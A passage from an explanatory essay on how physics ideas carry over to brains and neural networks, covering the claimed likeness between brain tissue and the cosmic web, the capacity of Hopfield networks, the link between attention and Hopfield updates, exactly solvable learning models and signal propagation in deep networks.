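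First they calculated power spectra, which show how strongly density varies at each length scale. The spectrum of the cerebellum between 0.01 and 1.6 mm closely followed that of dark matter between 1 and 100 Mpc, with good agreement over a factor of nearly 100 in scale. As controls they used images of clouds, tree branches, turbulent water and turbulent plasma, whose spectra followed more regular power laws and did not match.

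Next they turned the images into networks, marking dense spots as nodes and linking any two that were close enough. A node had 3.8 to 4.1 links on average in the cosmic web, 1.9 to 3.7 in the cerebellum and 4.6 to 5.4 in the cortex. They also computed the clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other. In all the networks, the coefficient's distribution had peaks between about 0.1 and 0.4.

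They report openly that several settings in this procedure depended on what the images or spectra looked like, or were arbitrary:

| Choice | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal scale of the spectra | 1.6 mm of tissue paired with 100 Mpc | Adjusted after a first comparison of the spectra |
| Magnification | 40×, leaving out 4× and 10× | Above 1–2 mm, the brain spectra were steeper than the cosmic ones |
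| Radius of nodes in tissue | Set by a density threshold | Threshold tuned until the radii looked right by eye |
| Linking length | 1.2 Mpc and 16 micrometres | An earlier study of galaxies, then rescaled to tissue |

The first choice affects the last, so the network comparison is not an independent check on the spectra. The rescaling is also imprecise. The length of 1.2 Mpc is 1.2% of 100 Mpc, but the same fraction of 1.6 mm is 19 micrometres, not 16. If the nodes were placed at random, the longer length would give each of them about 44% more links, raising the average for the cortex from about 5 to about 7, further from the cosmic web's 4.

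The study and its press release pair the scales differently. The University of Bologna's press release, *Does the human brain resemble the Universe?*, pairs 1 micrometre to 0.1 mm of cerebellum with 5 to 500 million light-years, so a millimetre of brain corresponds to about 25 times as much of the universe as in the study. The difference may be a slip, but a reader of the press release could not notice it, because no theory predicts what the ratio should be.

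The links are also not neural connections. A neuron can have an axon several millimetres long and communicate with cells far outside a 16-micrometre circle, while two neighbouring cells may have no connection at all. Vazza and Feletti acknowledge this and say long-range connections are crucial in the brain. They also warn that differently shaped structures can have the same power spectrum, that the darkness of a stain is only a proxy for density, and that the images are not especially alike on large scales. *Exploring Connections Between Cosmos & Mind Through Six Interactive Art Installations* (Neyrinck, Elul and colleagues, 2020) adds that nothing communicates along cosmic filaments, and that neurons have membranes and a definite centre, which the parts of the cosmic web lack.

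### Choosing what to compare with

Vazza and Feletti judged the clustering against a random network in which any two nodes are equally likely to be linked, regardless of distance. Such a network of the same size would have a clustering coefficient of at most 0.002, far below values of 0.1 to 0.4. But linking points by proximity produces clustering on its own, because two points near a third are probably near each other. Dall and Christensen, in *Random Geometric Graphs*, calculated that for points scattered at random in a space, the coefficient depends only on the number of dimensions, not on the number of points or links per point. In two dimensions it is about 0.59, as Antonioni and Tomassini (2012) also report in *Degree Correlations in Random Geometric Graphs*.

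The measured values are peaks of a distribution, so they are not directly comparable with this average, but they are no higher than proximity alone would produce. Raindrops on a pavement, analysed the same way, would also differ greatly from the random network. The clustering is therefore very weak evidence that brains and galaxies organise themselves by similar principles.

Kurz and Baranes (2025), in *AI-Assisted Geometric Analysis of Cultured Neuronal Networks*, defined nodes differently, as the points where the branches of cultured rat neurons meet or fork. They put the clustering coefficient at 0.4 to 0.6 for both neurons and the cosmic web, and also took this as agreement. They call the comparison suggestive rather than literal, and describe the ranges as comparable to within an order of magnitude. With a standard that loose, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted as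 a mismatch.

The number of nodes has a similar problem. Vazza and Feletti compare the brain's 86 billion neurons with about 50 billion galaxies, but the galaxy count includes only those at least as massive as the Milky Way. Their estimate for all galaxies is 2.6 trillion, 30 times the number of neurons.

Vazza and Feletti also put the memory capacity of the brain at about 2.5 petabytes and the information needed to describe the cosmic web at about 4.3 petabytes. The brain figure starts from a finding that synapses, the junctions between neurons, have 26 distinguishable strengths, so each can store log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Their article assigns 4.7 bits to each neuron instead of each synapse, but 86 billion neurons would then store only about 50 gigabytes. *The Strange Similarity of Neuron and Galaxy Networks*, their earlier article for the magazine Nautilus, gives the brain a hundred trillion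 connections. At 4.7 bits each, these would hold about 60 terabytes, a fortieth of the 2.5 petabytes. Vazza and Feletti call the match a "factoid" and allow that it may be a coincidence.

### What free choices cost

A rough count, with invented probabilities, shows how much a search can weaken a match. Suppose that ten horizontal positions of the spectra are different enough to matter. There were three magnifications, two brain tissues and two cosmic materials (dark matter and gas), which makes 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 120 possible comparisons. If each has a 1% chance of looking good by accident, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one accidental match is

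1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70

Suppose that a real connection would guarantee a match. If a researcher had named a single comparison in advance, a match would favour the connection by 1/0.01, or 100 to 1. If a match in any of the 120 comparisons would have counted, it favours the connection by only 1/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. On Good's scale, the weight falls from 2 to about 0.15. Neighbouring positions give similar results, so there are fewer than 120 independent comparisons. If there were 30, the ratio would be about 3.8 to 1.

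The strength of a numerical match as evidence depends on how many comparisons would have satisfied the researchers, including those they never ran. Good's penalty for complexity makes the same correction for formulas. A penalty of 3.8, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, corresponds to picking one formula out of about 6,300. A similar penalty applies to a power law if someone chooses the range of the fit after seeing the curve.

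The chance of accidental agreement over nearly two orders of magnitude may be much lower than 1%. Vazza and Feletti searched the full range of scales in the brain and the cosmic web for similar features, but they did not do the same for their controls, which were clouds, branches and turbulence. Doing so would help estimate that chance by showing how often the procedure finds a match between systems that nobody thinks are related.

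Brains and the cosmic web could still share a common principle. Kitaura (2026), in *Emergence of Complex Web Structures*, shows that sheets, filaments and knots arise naturally when matter moves from a nearly even starting state, because it rarely collapses at the same rate in all directions. Kitaura suggests that the same mathematical language may be useful for brains, but tests it only on simulated cosmic fields and does not claim that the underlying dynamics are the same, so for neurons it remains a proposed description. An easier next step would be to apply the published scale ratio, threshold and linking length, unchanged, to brain tissue from other people. A match would then count almost fully as evidence, because no settings would be left to adjust.

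## What did the Hopfield model carry over from magnets to memory?

Unlike the comparison of brains with the cosmic web, John Hopfield's comparison of memory with a magnet started from an equation. Hopfield, a physicist, wanted to know whether many simple neurons could collectively recall things without a circuit designed for the purpose. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), he gives the example of a journal reference that a good memory should complete from one author's name and the year, even if the name is misspelled.

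Many physical systems settle into stable states, as a ball released on a hilly surface rolls down and comes to rest at the bottom of a nearby valley. If each valley floor represents a memory and the starting point represents an incomplete cue, the ball's descent represents recall. A state that the system settles into from nearby starting points is called an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin. Spin glasses have a great many valleys, but their locations are random, so Hopfield needed a way to put valleys at the states that represent the memories.

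### Storing a pattern and recalling it

The model has N units, each with a state sᵢ of +1 (active) or −1 (inactive). A memory is a pattern ξ that gives every unit one of these values. The weights come from the stored patterns:

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ ξⱼ, with Jᵢᵢ = 0

Each pattern adds a term to the sum, which raises the weight between two units that agree in that pattern and lowers the weight between two that differ. The rule is called Hebbian after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that the connection between neurons strengthens when they are active together.

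To recall a pattern, the program starts from a cue and picks one unit at a time. It computes the field on that unit, hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ, and gives the unit the same sign as its field, or leaves it unchanged if the field is zero. It stops when no unit would change.

The energy has the same form as in the Ising model, E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ. When the weights are symmetric (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ), the terms that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢhᵢ, and a flip of unit i leaves all the other terms alone. The flip therefore changes the energy by

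ΔE = 2sᵢhᵢ

A unit flips only if its state and its field have opposite signs, so ΔE is negative for every flip. The network therefore can't return to a state it has left, and because it has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing.

Suppose a network of four units stores the pattern (+, +, −, −). The weight is +0.25 between the first two units and between the last two, and −0.25 for every other pair. The cue is (+, +, −, +), which has the last unit wrong. The field on that unit is

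h₄ = (−0.25)(+1) + (−0.25)(+1) + (0.25)(−1) = −0.75

The unit is at +1, so it flips. The energy falls from 0 to −1.5, which matches 2 × (+1) × (−0.75). The fields on the other three units already agree with their states, so the network recovers the pattern whichever unit the program picks first. The mirror image (−, −, +, +) has the same energy and is also an attractor. A cue with two units wrong is equally far from the pattern and its mirror image, and the order of updates determines which one the network reaches.

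Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses how much the proof depends on its conditions. If two units have weights J₁₂ = 1 and J₂₁ = −1, the first copies the second and the second takes the opposite state to the first, so they cycle forever. Even with symmetric weights, units can cycle if they all update at once. With a weight of +1 between them, two units in states (+, −) switch to (−, +) and back forever.

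With a single stored pattern, the model is equivalent to a magnet whose spins all interact equally. If we describe each unit by whether it agrees with the pattern, every weight becomes +1/N, and the overlap m = (1/N) Σ ξᵢsᵢ is the magnetisation. In the example, the overlap rises from 0.5 to 1.

### How many memories fit?

Patterns stored in the same weights interfere with one another. Suppose the network is exactly in one stored pattern. That pattern contributes a field of size 1 that holds each unit in place, and the others contribute crosstalk, a sum of small random terms. If the p patterns are random and independent, the crosstalk has a variance of about α = p/N. A unit flips when the crosstalk opposes the pattern and exceeds 1. If the crosstalk follows a normal distribution, that happens to about 0.08% of units at α = 0.1 and 1.3% at α = 0.2, which suggests that recall declines gradually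 as more patterns are stored.

In Hopfield's simulations of a network with 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units.

The bell-curve estimate leaves out feedback. A unit in the wrong state alters the fields on the others, which can push more of them over. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, included this feedback by treating the network as a spin glass. They used the replica method, which physicists had developed for disordered magnets and which averages over the disorder by studying several copies of the system together. For a very large network without random switching (zero temperature in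 this model), the problem reduces to three equations:

m = erf(m/√(2αr))

r = 1/(1 − C)²

C = √(2/(παr)) exp(−m²/(2αr))

Here erf is the error function, which comes from the area under a bell curve. C measures how strongly the units respond to a small change in their fields, and r is the factor by which feedback multiplies the variance of the crosstalk. Setting C to zero makes r equal to 1 and recovers the simple estimate.

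For small α the equations have a solution with m close to 1, which means the network recalls a pattern. This solution disappears at α ≈ 0.138, and above that value no solution has m greater than zero. Just below it, m is still 0.967, with about 1.5% of the units wrong, so the order parameter m jumps to zero, as at a first-order transition. A network of 1,000 units therefore goes from nearly perfect recall to none at about 138 patterns.

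The calculation also showed, as the simple estimate could not, that the memories are the lowest-energy states when α is below about 0.051. Between 0.051 and 0.138, spin-glass states unrelated to any single memory have lower energy. Recall still works in this range because high energy barriers surround the memories.

The theory also resolved an apparent contradiction with other researchers' proof that the patterns are exactly stable only if p is below N/(2 ln N). For 10,000 units, that limit is about 540 patterns, far fewer than 1,380, because it requires recall without a single error. At 1,000 patterns, the theory gives about nine wrong units out of 10,000 in each recalled memory, which is harmless for most purposes.

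The threshold was calculated with the replica method, which is not rigorous, and the calculation assumed that all the copies are equivalent, which fails at very low temperature. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, collects the later results. Relaxing the assumption in two stages moves the threshold from 0.137906 to 0.138186 and then 0.138187, and mathematicians have a lower bound of 0.113. Simulations in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987) showed that some overlap with the patterns remains above the threshold, but with too many errors to be useful. Hopfield's 0.15 is a weaker check on the threshold than it appears, because his 1982 simulations used states of 0 and 1, and he noted that switching to ±1 doubles what the network can store at a given accuracy.

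Physicists got the figure of 0.138 patterns per unit from the comparison with magnets. It isn't apparent from the Hebbian rule, and the obvious estimate didn't predict the threshold or how suddenly recall fails there. The figure applies to random, independent patterns, though. When Hopfield stored two patterns that differed in only 10 of 100 units, their energy valleys often merged. Stojnic has calculated the capacity of a network that stores several noisy copies of each pattern and has to recover the original, which it never stored. The theory agrees closely with simulations of around 1,000 units.

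The energy landscape also has minima other than the stored patterns. For example, a majority vote among three stored patterns can be a stable state, with an energy of about −3N/8 compared with −N/2 for a true memory. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and ran it from random starting states. About 85% of the runs ended in a memory or its mirror image, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

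### What came from physics and what did not

The Ising model was ready for this use because physicists, who had thought it too crude to represent the forces in real materials, came to value it in the 1960s as a general model of cooperative behaviour. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014) describe this change in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*. They call the Ising model a model template, meaning a mathematical structure together with a general idea of what kind of phenomenon it describes.

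Hopfield had to adapt the spin-glass model substantially to make it a model of memory. Knuuttila and Loettgers point out in their later study that he took the energy function from physics but the rule for the weights from neuroscience. He also had to specify how the network moves between states, because recall is a path from one state to another and physicists had used the spin-glass model mainly to calculate equilibrium averages.

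Knuuttila and Loettgers's objection to Humphreys rests on their claim that temperature and phase transitions correspond to no measured property of neural networks. This is a fair point about brains. But in a simulated network, the programmer makes the weights symmetric and sets the randomness of the switching, so the assumptions hold by construction and the capacity can be deduced from them. The risky step is applying the result to living tissue, which relies on analogy.

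The reaction to Hopfield and Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize showed a similar ambiguity. Some physicists complained that the work was computer science. In Dehghani's account, Hopfield's Nobel lecture treats physics as both a list of subjects and a way of choosing variables and asking which collective regularities survive microscopic complexity. The capacity calculation, which Hopfield did not do himself, is physics on that view, but a narrower view would exclude a theory of networks that exist only in computers. This dispute is about the boundaries of physics and does not affect the calculated capacity of 0.138.

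### Differences between the model and a brain

Real synapses run one way, so a neuron may influence another that has no direct influence on it. The energy proof does not apply to such networks. Hopfield simulated networks in which every connection was one-way and found that they still had stable memories, but with more errors. The signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of √2, so the networks could store about half as many memories at the same accuracy. In networks of 30 units with random asymmetric weights, most runs still settled into one of a few stable states. Some entered a short cycle or wandered within a small region.

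Neurons also do not have just two states. In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, Hopfield (1984) let each unit's output vary smoothly with its input. Adding a term to the energy for each unit's response curve restores the proof, provided that the weights are symmetric and output always rises with input. The network also works with crude synapses. When Hopfield replaced every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign, the network could still hold 2/π, or about 64%, as many memories.

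Attractors survive these changes, but the energy function often does not. *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, a chapter of the textbook Neuronal Dynamics, makes the same distinction, noting that the attractor picture still applies to more realistic networks of spiking neurons. But the 2014 textbook also noted that there was no convincing spiking model in which each neuron takes part in several memories.

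### Attractors in living brains

The clearest evidence comes from circuits that track direction and position. In the fruit fly's ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped brain structure, different places on the ring correspond to different headings. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported in 2015 that a single patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and persists in darkness. Some unnoticed input could still have caused this. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring while recording from flies that were flying with their heads fixed. The artificial patch replaced the natural one, and the circuit then maintained it. A ring of attractor states should behave this way, and the result is hard to explain if the patch merely follows sensory input.

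Grid cells are found in a region next to the hippocampus, and each one fires when the animal is at any point on a hexagonal grid of places. In 2022 Richard Gardner, Erik Hermansen and colleagues published simultaneous recordings of many hundreds of grid cells from three rats. They treated the cells' joint activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, then used topology to find the shape these points formed. For cells with the same grid spacing, the shape was a torus, the surface of a doughnut, as attractor models had predicted.

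The grid cells kept their positions on the torus during sleep, when the animal was not moving through any room. Attractor models predict this, unlike models in which the grid pattern simply passes forward from other inputs. The sleep result is stronger evidence than recordings from a moving animal, which would not be enough because any group of cells whose firing repeats in two directions across the floor will trace out a torus, whatever the wiring.

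Both findings support the idea that recurrent circuits hold themselves in stable states. But these attractors form a continuous ring or surface, without a separate valley for each memory, so they provide little evidence about Hebbian storage and none about capacity. The evidence is weaker for memories of particular items. Neuronal Dynamics calls it unclear whether the raised activity in cortex while an animal remembers an item is related to attractors.

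### Is attention a Hopfield network?

In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield increased the capacity by changing the shape of the energy valleys. In the original model, each stored pattern lowers the energy by the square of its match with the network's state. Their dense associative memory uses a higher power n. With 100 units, the right pattern has a match of 100 and a random one has a match of about 10. Squaring makes the ratio 100 to 1, and a fourth power makes it 10,000 to 1, so it takes far more wrong patterns to outweigh the right one. With N units, the capacity grows as Nⁿ⁻¹ instead of N. This requires interactions among n units at once, which normal synapses and hardware don't provide, though Krotov and Hopfield later reproduced them with ordinary pairwise connections by adding a layer of hidden units.

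Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, went on to a version with an exponential reward and states that can take any value. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, one update is

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The softmax turns each match z into a weight proportional to exp(βz), and the new state is the weighted average of the patterns. These are Boltzmann weights, with 1/β as a temperature that sets how strongly the best match dominates the average. This temperature is separate from training noise and from the sampling temperature of a language model.

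For example, suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the cue is (0.8, 0.2). With β = 5, one update gives (0.95, 0.05) and a second gives (0.99, 0.01), so the network retrieves the first pattern. With β = 1, the updates give (0.65, 0.35) and then (0.57, 0.43), so the state moves towards the average of the two patterns.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain a very similar formula. They represent each piece of text as a list of numbers and derive a query, a key and a value from it. In a step called attention, a piece's query q is compared with the keys K of other pieces, and the output is a weighted average of their values V:

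output = softmax(q·K/√d) V

where d is the length of a key. If the keys are the stored patterns, the query is the state and β is 1/√d, then the weights are identical to those in the Hopfield update. The outputs are identical too if the values equal the keys. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) gives the exact case as a transformer with a single attention head whose projection matrices change nothing. Trained transformers meet only part of this description.

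| Condition | Trained transformer |
|---|---|
| Softmax weights from query–key matches | Yes, by design |
| Values equal to the keys, or a fixed linear function of them | Not in general |
| Same update repeated until the state settles | No, each layer acts once and has its own weights |
| No other operations | No, there are several heads, normalisation and further layers |

Ramsauer and colleagues handle the second condition by multiplying the retrieved pattern by another matrix, which makes the values a linear function of the keys. They then replace the product of two matrices with the single matrix that transformers use. This lets a value contain information that its key has lost, since keys are usually much shorter than the representations they come from. As a consequence, Bhandarkar and McClelland (2025) explain in *Neural Computation Without Slots*, a network that pairs keys with different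 values only runs forward and, unlike Hopfield's, can't be iterated until it settles.

So the shared equation covers one step of the update. The theorems about falling energy and convergence concern many steps, so they do not carry over automatically. The capacity theorem guarantees storage that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, for random patterns of a fixed length, but the guaranteed number can be small. For the two settings that Ramsauer and colleagues work through, their formula gives about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75. These are lower bounds, and the true capacity may be much higher.

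"Hopfield Networks Is All You Need" describes groups of text pieces in BERT, a language model from 2018, as metastable states of a Hopfield network, but its analysis doesn't show that they are metastable. For each attention head, the paper counts how many pieces of text it takes to make up 90% of the softmax weight. Many heads in the early layers averaged over more than half of the text, while medium-sized groups were most common in the last layers. These counts come from a single step and would be the same if no energy function existed. Showing that a state is metastable would require repeating the update and checking whether the state persists. The comparison was more useful for designing new layers, which beat earlier methods on three of four benchmarks that involve classifying sets of items.

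Later work has tested trained networks for the symmetry that Hopfield's proof needs. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) examines the matrix that determines how strongly one piece of text attends to another. This matrix is highly symmetric in models that learn from text on both sides of a gap, as BERT does, and strongly directional in models that learn to predict the next piece, as most chatbots do. In the directional models, later text also draws on earlier text but never the reverse, so if we treat the pieces as interacting spins, the couplings are one-way. Models like BERT trained faster when the matrix started out symmetric.

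An energy function can still be useful without the full analogy. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) interprets standard transformer layers as steps that lower a suitably defined energy, and uses this interpretation to design layers that model text better. The link with memory is clear only for the part of the energy that corresponds to attention. For the rest, the paper leaves open what the capacity would be and whether repeated steps would converge.

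The link from attention back to the brain is looser still. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) classes it as a functional analogy, meaning that the two do a similar job but share no known biological mechanism. Bhandarkar and McClelland are trying to supply such a mechanism. The standard modern Hopfield network gives each memory its own neuron, whereas recordings from the hippocampus suggest that the brain uses small, overlapping groups of neurons. When Bhandarkar and McClelland spread each memory over such a group in a simulation, the network kept older memories better and the newest ones slightly worse.

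## What do exactly solvable models of learning predict about real networks?

Theorists calculated the capacity of Hopfield's network from the network's own definition, so the result did not depend on any real magnet. They have studied learning in the same way, simplifying a network and its data until the mathematics of disordered magnets can solve the learning problem exactly. These solutions do not depend on a likeness between networks and materials, but it is uncertain whether results from the simplified models also hold for real networks.

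### A student that learns from a teacher

In 1989 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida studied two networks of the same design, a teacher and a student. The teacher, whose weights are hidden from the student, labels random inputs. The student receives the inputs and labels and has to find weights that reproduce the labels. Because theorists know the teacher, they can calculate the student's error on new inputs.

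The simplest case is the perceptron, a single unit that outputs the sign of its weighted sum. Suppose that it has n weights, each +1 or −1, and that the student sees m = αn examples. If the student differs from the teacher in a fraction d of its weights, the overlap between them is R = 1 − 2d. For random inputs and large n, the student then mislabels a fraction

ε = arccos(R)/π

of new inputs, which is a half at R = 0, a third at R = 0.5 and zero at R = 1.

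Learning becomes a counting problem: how many students agree with every example so far? About exp(nH(d)) students differ from the teacher in a fraction d of their weights, where H(d) = −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). Each survives an example with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of survivors is

exp(n[H(d) + α ln(1 − ε)])

When the bracket is negative, a large network has essentially no surviving students at that distance. Students very close to the teacher disappear early because there are so few of them. At α = 0.85, none that differ from the teacher in only 1% of their weights remain. The last students to disappear, at α ≈ 1.45, differ from the teacher in about 15% of their weights and mislabel a quarter of inputs. The error therefore drops from a sizeable value straight to zero.

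This count predicts the jump too late because a few unusual sets of examples leave many survivors and raise the average. The replica method instead calculates the typical number and predicts the jump at α ≈ 1.249, or about 1,250 examples for 1,000 weights. The overlap is an order parameter, and the jump is a first-order phase transition. The jump comes from adding examples, unlike grokking, which is a delay during training on a fixed set.

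Physicists had the replica formulas decades before anyone proved them. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved them for a broad class of one-layer models, in the limit where n and m grow in proportion. The proof requires the numbers in each input to be independent, with mean zero and the same variance, but they can follow any distribution that meets these conditions. It does not prove that the replica method is valid in general, or that the Hopfield capacity is 0.138.

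The theorem gives the lowest error that any student could reach, even one with unlimited time that knows how the teacher's weights were drawn. Practical algorithms can do worse. A fast method called message passing, which Barbier and colleagues also analysed exactly, learns the binary perceptron perfectly only above α ≈ 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the examples determine the teacher's weights, but the algorithm fails to find them. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that succeeds in this range and were inclined to think none exists.

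The gap can be much wider for ordinary networks. In another of these models, the label depends on whether the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction. One example per weight is enough in principle, and message passing needs 1.566. A standard network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, with far more examples and many more steps. So an exact learning curve of this kind is a limit on what training can achieve, and it may poorly predict what gradient descent will do.

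The shape of the curve also depends on the model. If the perceptron's weights are continuous, with some fixed at zero, the optimal error falls smoothly, without a jump.

### How far does a signal travel?

Practical networks have many layers, and the most useful calculations have been about what happens in them before training starts. Training begins from random weights. Consider layers of n units each, with every weight drawn independently with mean zero and variance w/n. Each unit is a ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Let q(l) be the mean square of the sums in layer l. The sums are symmetric about zero, so on average the ReLU removes half of their mean square. A sum in the next layer has n terms, each with a mean square of w/n times what is left:

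q(l+1) = n × (w/n) × q(l)/2 = (w/2) q(l)

With w = 2, the signal stays the same size at any depth. With w = 1, q halves at each layer, so after 50 layers it has shrunk by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. With w = 3, it has grown by a factor of more than 600 million over the same depth. Gradients follow the same rule as they pass back through the network during training, so with w = 1 the gradients that reach the early layers carry almost no information about how to change their weights.

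*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derived this rule and tested it on networks that classify photographs. An older derivation, which treated the units as linear, had recommended w = 1. In a 30-layer network, training worked with w = 2 but made no progress with w = 1. In a 22-layer network, both values worked, although w = 2 began to reduce the error sooner. According to the theory, the typical signal with w = 1 was about 2,000 times too small at 22 layers and 30,000 times too small at 30. The recursion therefore gives the right starting value, but it does not predict how much the signal can shrink before training fails.

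Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, later replaced the heuristic derivation with a proof. But *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) points out that the variances are still averages over many random networks and need not describe any single one. With w = 2 and 50 layers of 50 units, for example, chance variations compound from layer to layer. A few networks with very large signals keep the average of q constant, but in a typical network q falls to less than a tenth of its starting value. With 1,000 units per layer, the typical fall is only about 12%. The recursion is therefore trustworthy when a network is much wider than it is deep.

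A signal can also keep its size and lose its content. If two different inputs produce nearly the same activity in some layer, the later layers cannot tell them apart. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated how the correlation between two inputs changes with depth in very wide networks. Their units used a smooth function (tanh) that levels off for large inputs. When the random weights are small, all inputs become more and more alike, which they call the ordered phase. When the weights are large, even very similar inputs drift apart, which they call the chaotic phase. In both phases the correlation approaches a fixed value, and the remaining difference from that value shrinks by a factor χ per layer. After l layers, it is proportional to

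χˡ = exp(−l/ξ), where ξ = −1/ln χ

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which information about the inputs fades by a factor of e. It is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and 99.5 for χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the boundary between the phases, where χ = 1. Both χ and ξ can be calculated from the variances of the starting weights, without training the network.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ for both sets of images, both training algorithms and every length of training they tried. The theory does not explain the factor of six, which they found by drawing several multiples of ξ over the results. The agreement on the overall scale is therefore partly a fit, but the theory did predict how trainable depth varied with the weights.

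A second experiment tested the theory more strictly by using dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. According to the theory, any amount of dropout removes the boundary at which ξ is infinite, so even slight dropout should impose a maximum trainable depth. With 1% of units switched off, networks trained only up to about 100 layers, as predicted. The experiment also indicated that this limit depends on the correlations between inputs rather than on the size of the gradients, because near the boundary that exists without dropout, adding dropout destroys the correlations but leaves gradient size stable.

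Their calculation did not apply to ReLUs, whose output has no upper limit. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) adapts the same depth scale to ReLU networks with multiplicative noise. In these networks, the signal keeps its size at w = 2/μ, where μ is the mean square of the noise.

### Ten thousand layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. They found the same boundary between order and chaos, but a convolutional network has many depth scales, one for each spatial pattern in the signal. With ordinary random filters, only the spatially uniform patterns survive at great depth.

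The theory explained a failure in the researchers' own experiments. They first started training from orthogonal filters, which preserve the length of every signal, not just the average length. This let them train networks of up to 8,192 layers, but the deepest did little better on new images than a network that ignores spatial layout. The theory suggested putting all of each filter's initial weight at its centre, so that every spatial pattern survives. With that change, a 10,000-layer network reached 99% accuracy on new handwritten digits and 82% on new colour photographs.

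This starting point would be hard to find by trial and error, so the result is strong evidence that the theory has identified what makes deep networks trainable. It doesn't show that such depth is useful, since Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on new images stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept more of the image's resolution reached 89.9% accuracy. They concluded that the shortcuts between layers in modern networks probably do more than make training easier.

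### Training in very wide networks

So far the weights have been random and fixed. To follow training, theorists let the number of units in each layer go to infinity, and the result depends on how they scale the output. If a network has one hidden layer of N units and its output is the sum of their contributions times 1/√N, the gradient for each unit's weights is proportional to 1/√N. A training step therefore moves those weights by about that much. Each move changes the output by about 1/√N × 1/√N = 1/N, so all N together change it by an amount that does not shrink as N grows. The network can therefore learn a new function while each of its weights hardly moves.

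This is called lazy training. Because the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, a straight-line approximation to the network holds throughout, and training reduces to a form of linear regression. All that matters about the architecture is how similar the gradients for two inputs are:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The neural tangent kernel is a function that stays constant during training, so it can be used to calculate the whole course of training and the expected error on new data.

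Even in linear regression, the error on new data peaks when the model can only just fit its training data, then falls again as the model becomes overparameterised. Suppose we fit p weights to 100 noisy examples with independent Gaussian inputs. For p below 99, noise in the labels adds p/(99 − p) times its own variance to the error on new data. This factor is about 1 for p = 50, 10 for p = 90 and 98 for p = 98. Above p = 101, if we choose the smallest weights that fit the examples, the factor becomes 100/(p − 101), which falls to about 1 at p = 200. Deep networks show a similar peak, which surprised people when they saw it, though Huang and Deng note that a complete theory exists only for simpler models.

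Lazy networks do not change their internal representations during training. Deep networks are effective in large part because they adapt their representations to the task, which is called feature learning, so the lazy theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, describe an even stricter case, the Gaussian process limit, in which the representations do not depend on the labels.

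If we multiply the output by 1/N instead, and raise the learning rate to match, each weight has to move a long way to have the same effect. This is the rich, or mean-field, limit. Theorists describe it by tracking the distribution of the units' weights, with each unit responding to the combined effect of the others. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a student network with 200 hidden units learned from a teacher network with three. The student's weights grew and lined up with the teacher's when the output multiplier was small, but they barely moved when it was 300 times larger, although the loss still fell.

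The rich limit is closer to practice but much harder to solve, especially for many layers. One way to get exact results is to remove the non-linear functions from the units. A two-layer network of this kind can represent only linear functions, but its training is still non-linear, because the two layers' weights multiply each other. Under suitable starting conditions, the task splits into independent components, and the network's version u of a component of strength s grows as

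du/dt = 2u(s − u)

If u starts at 0.001, a component of strength 4 is half learned at about t = 1.0 and one of strength 1 at about t = 3.5. The network learns the strongest components first, and it learns each one fairly abruptly after a long wait. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complicated ones, but this matches the model only qualitatively.

The limit of infinite width with a fixed amount of data also leaves out how real models improve as width and data grow together. Helias and colleagues therefore study feature learning in a limit where the number of examples and the width go to infinity in proportion. Other researchers calculate corrections for finite width, some using renormalization group methods.

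### Choosing a learning rate on a small model

The clearest practical result of this work concerns the learning rate, which engineers used to tune by trial and error. Each trial on a large model takes a lot of compute. Engineers could tune a small model instead, but the rate they find will be wrong for the large model if the best learning rate changes with width, and a rough calculation shows why it should change.

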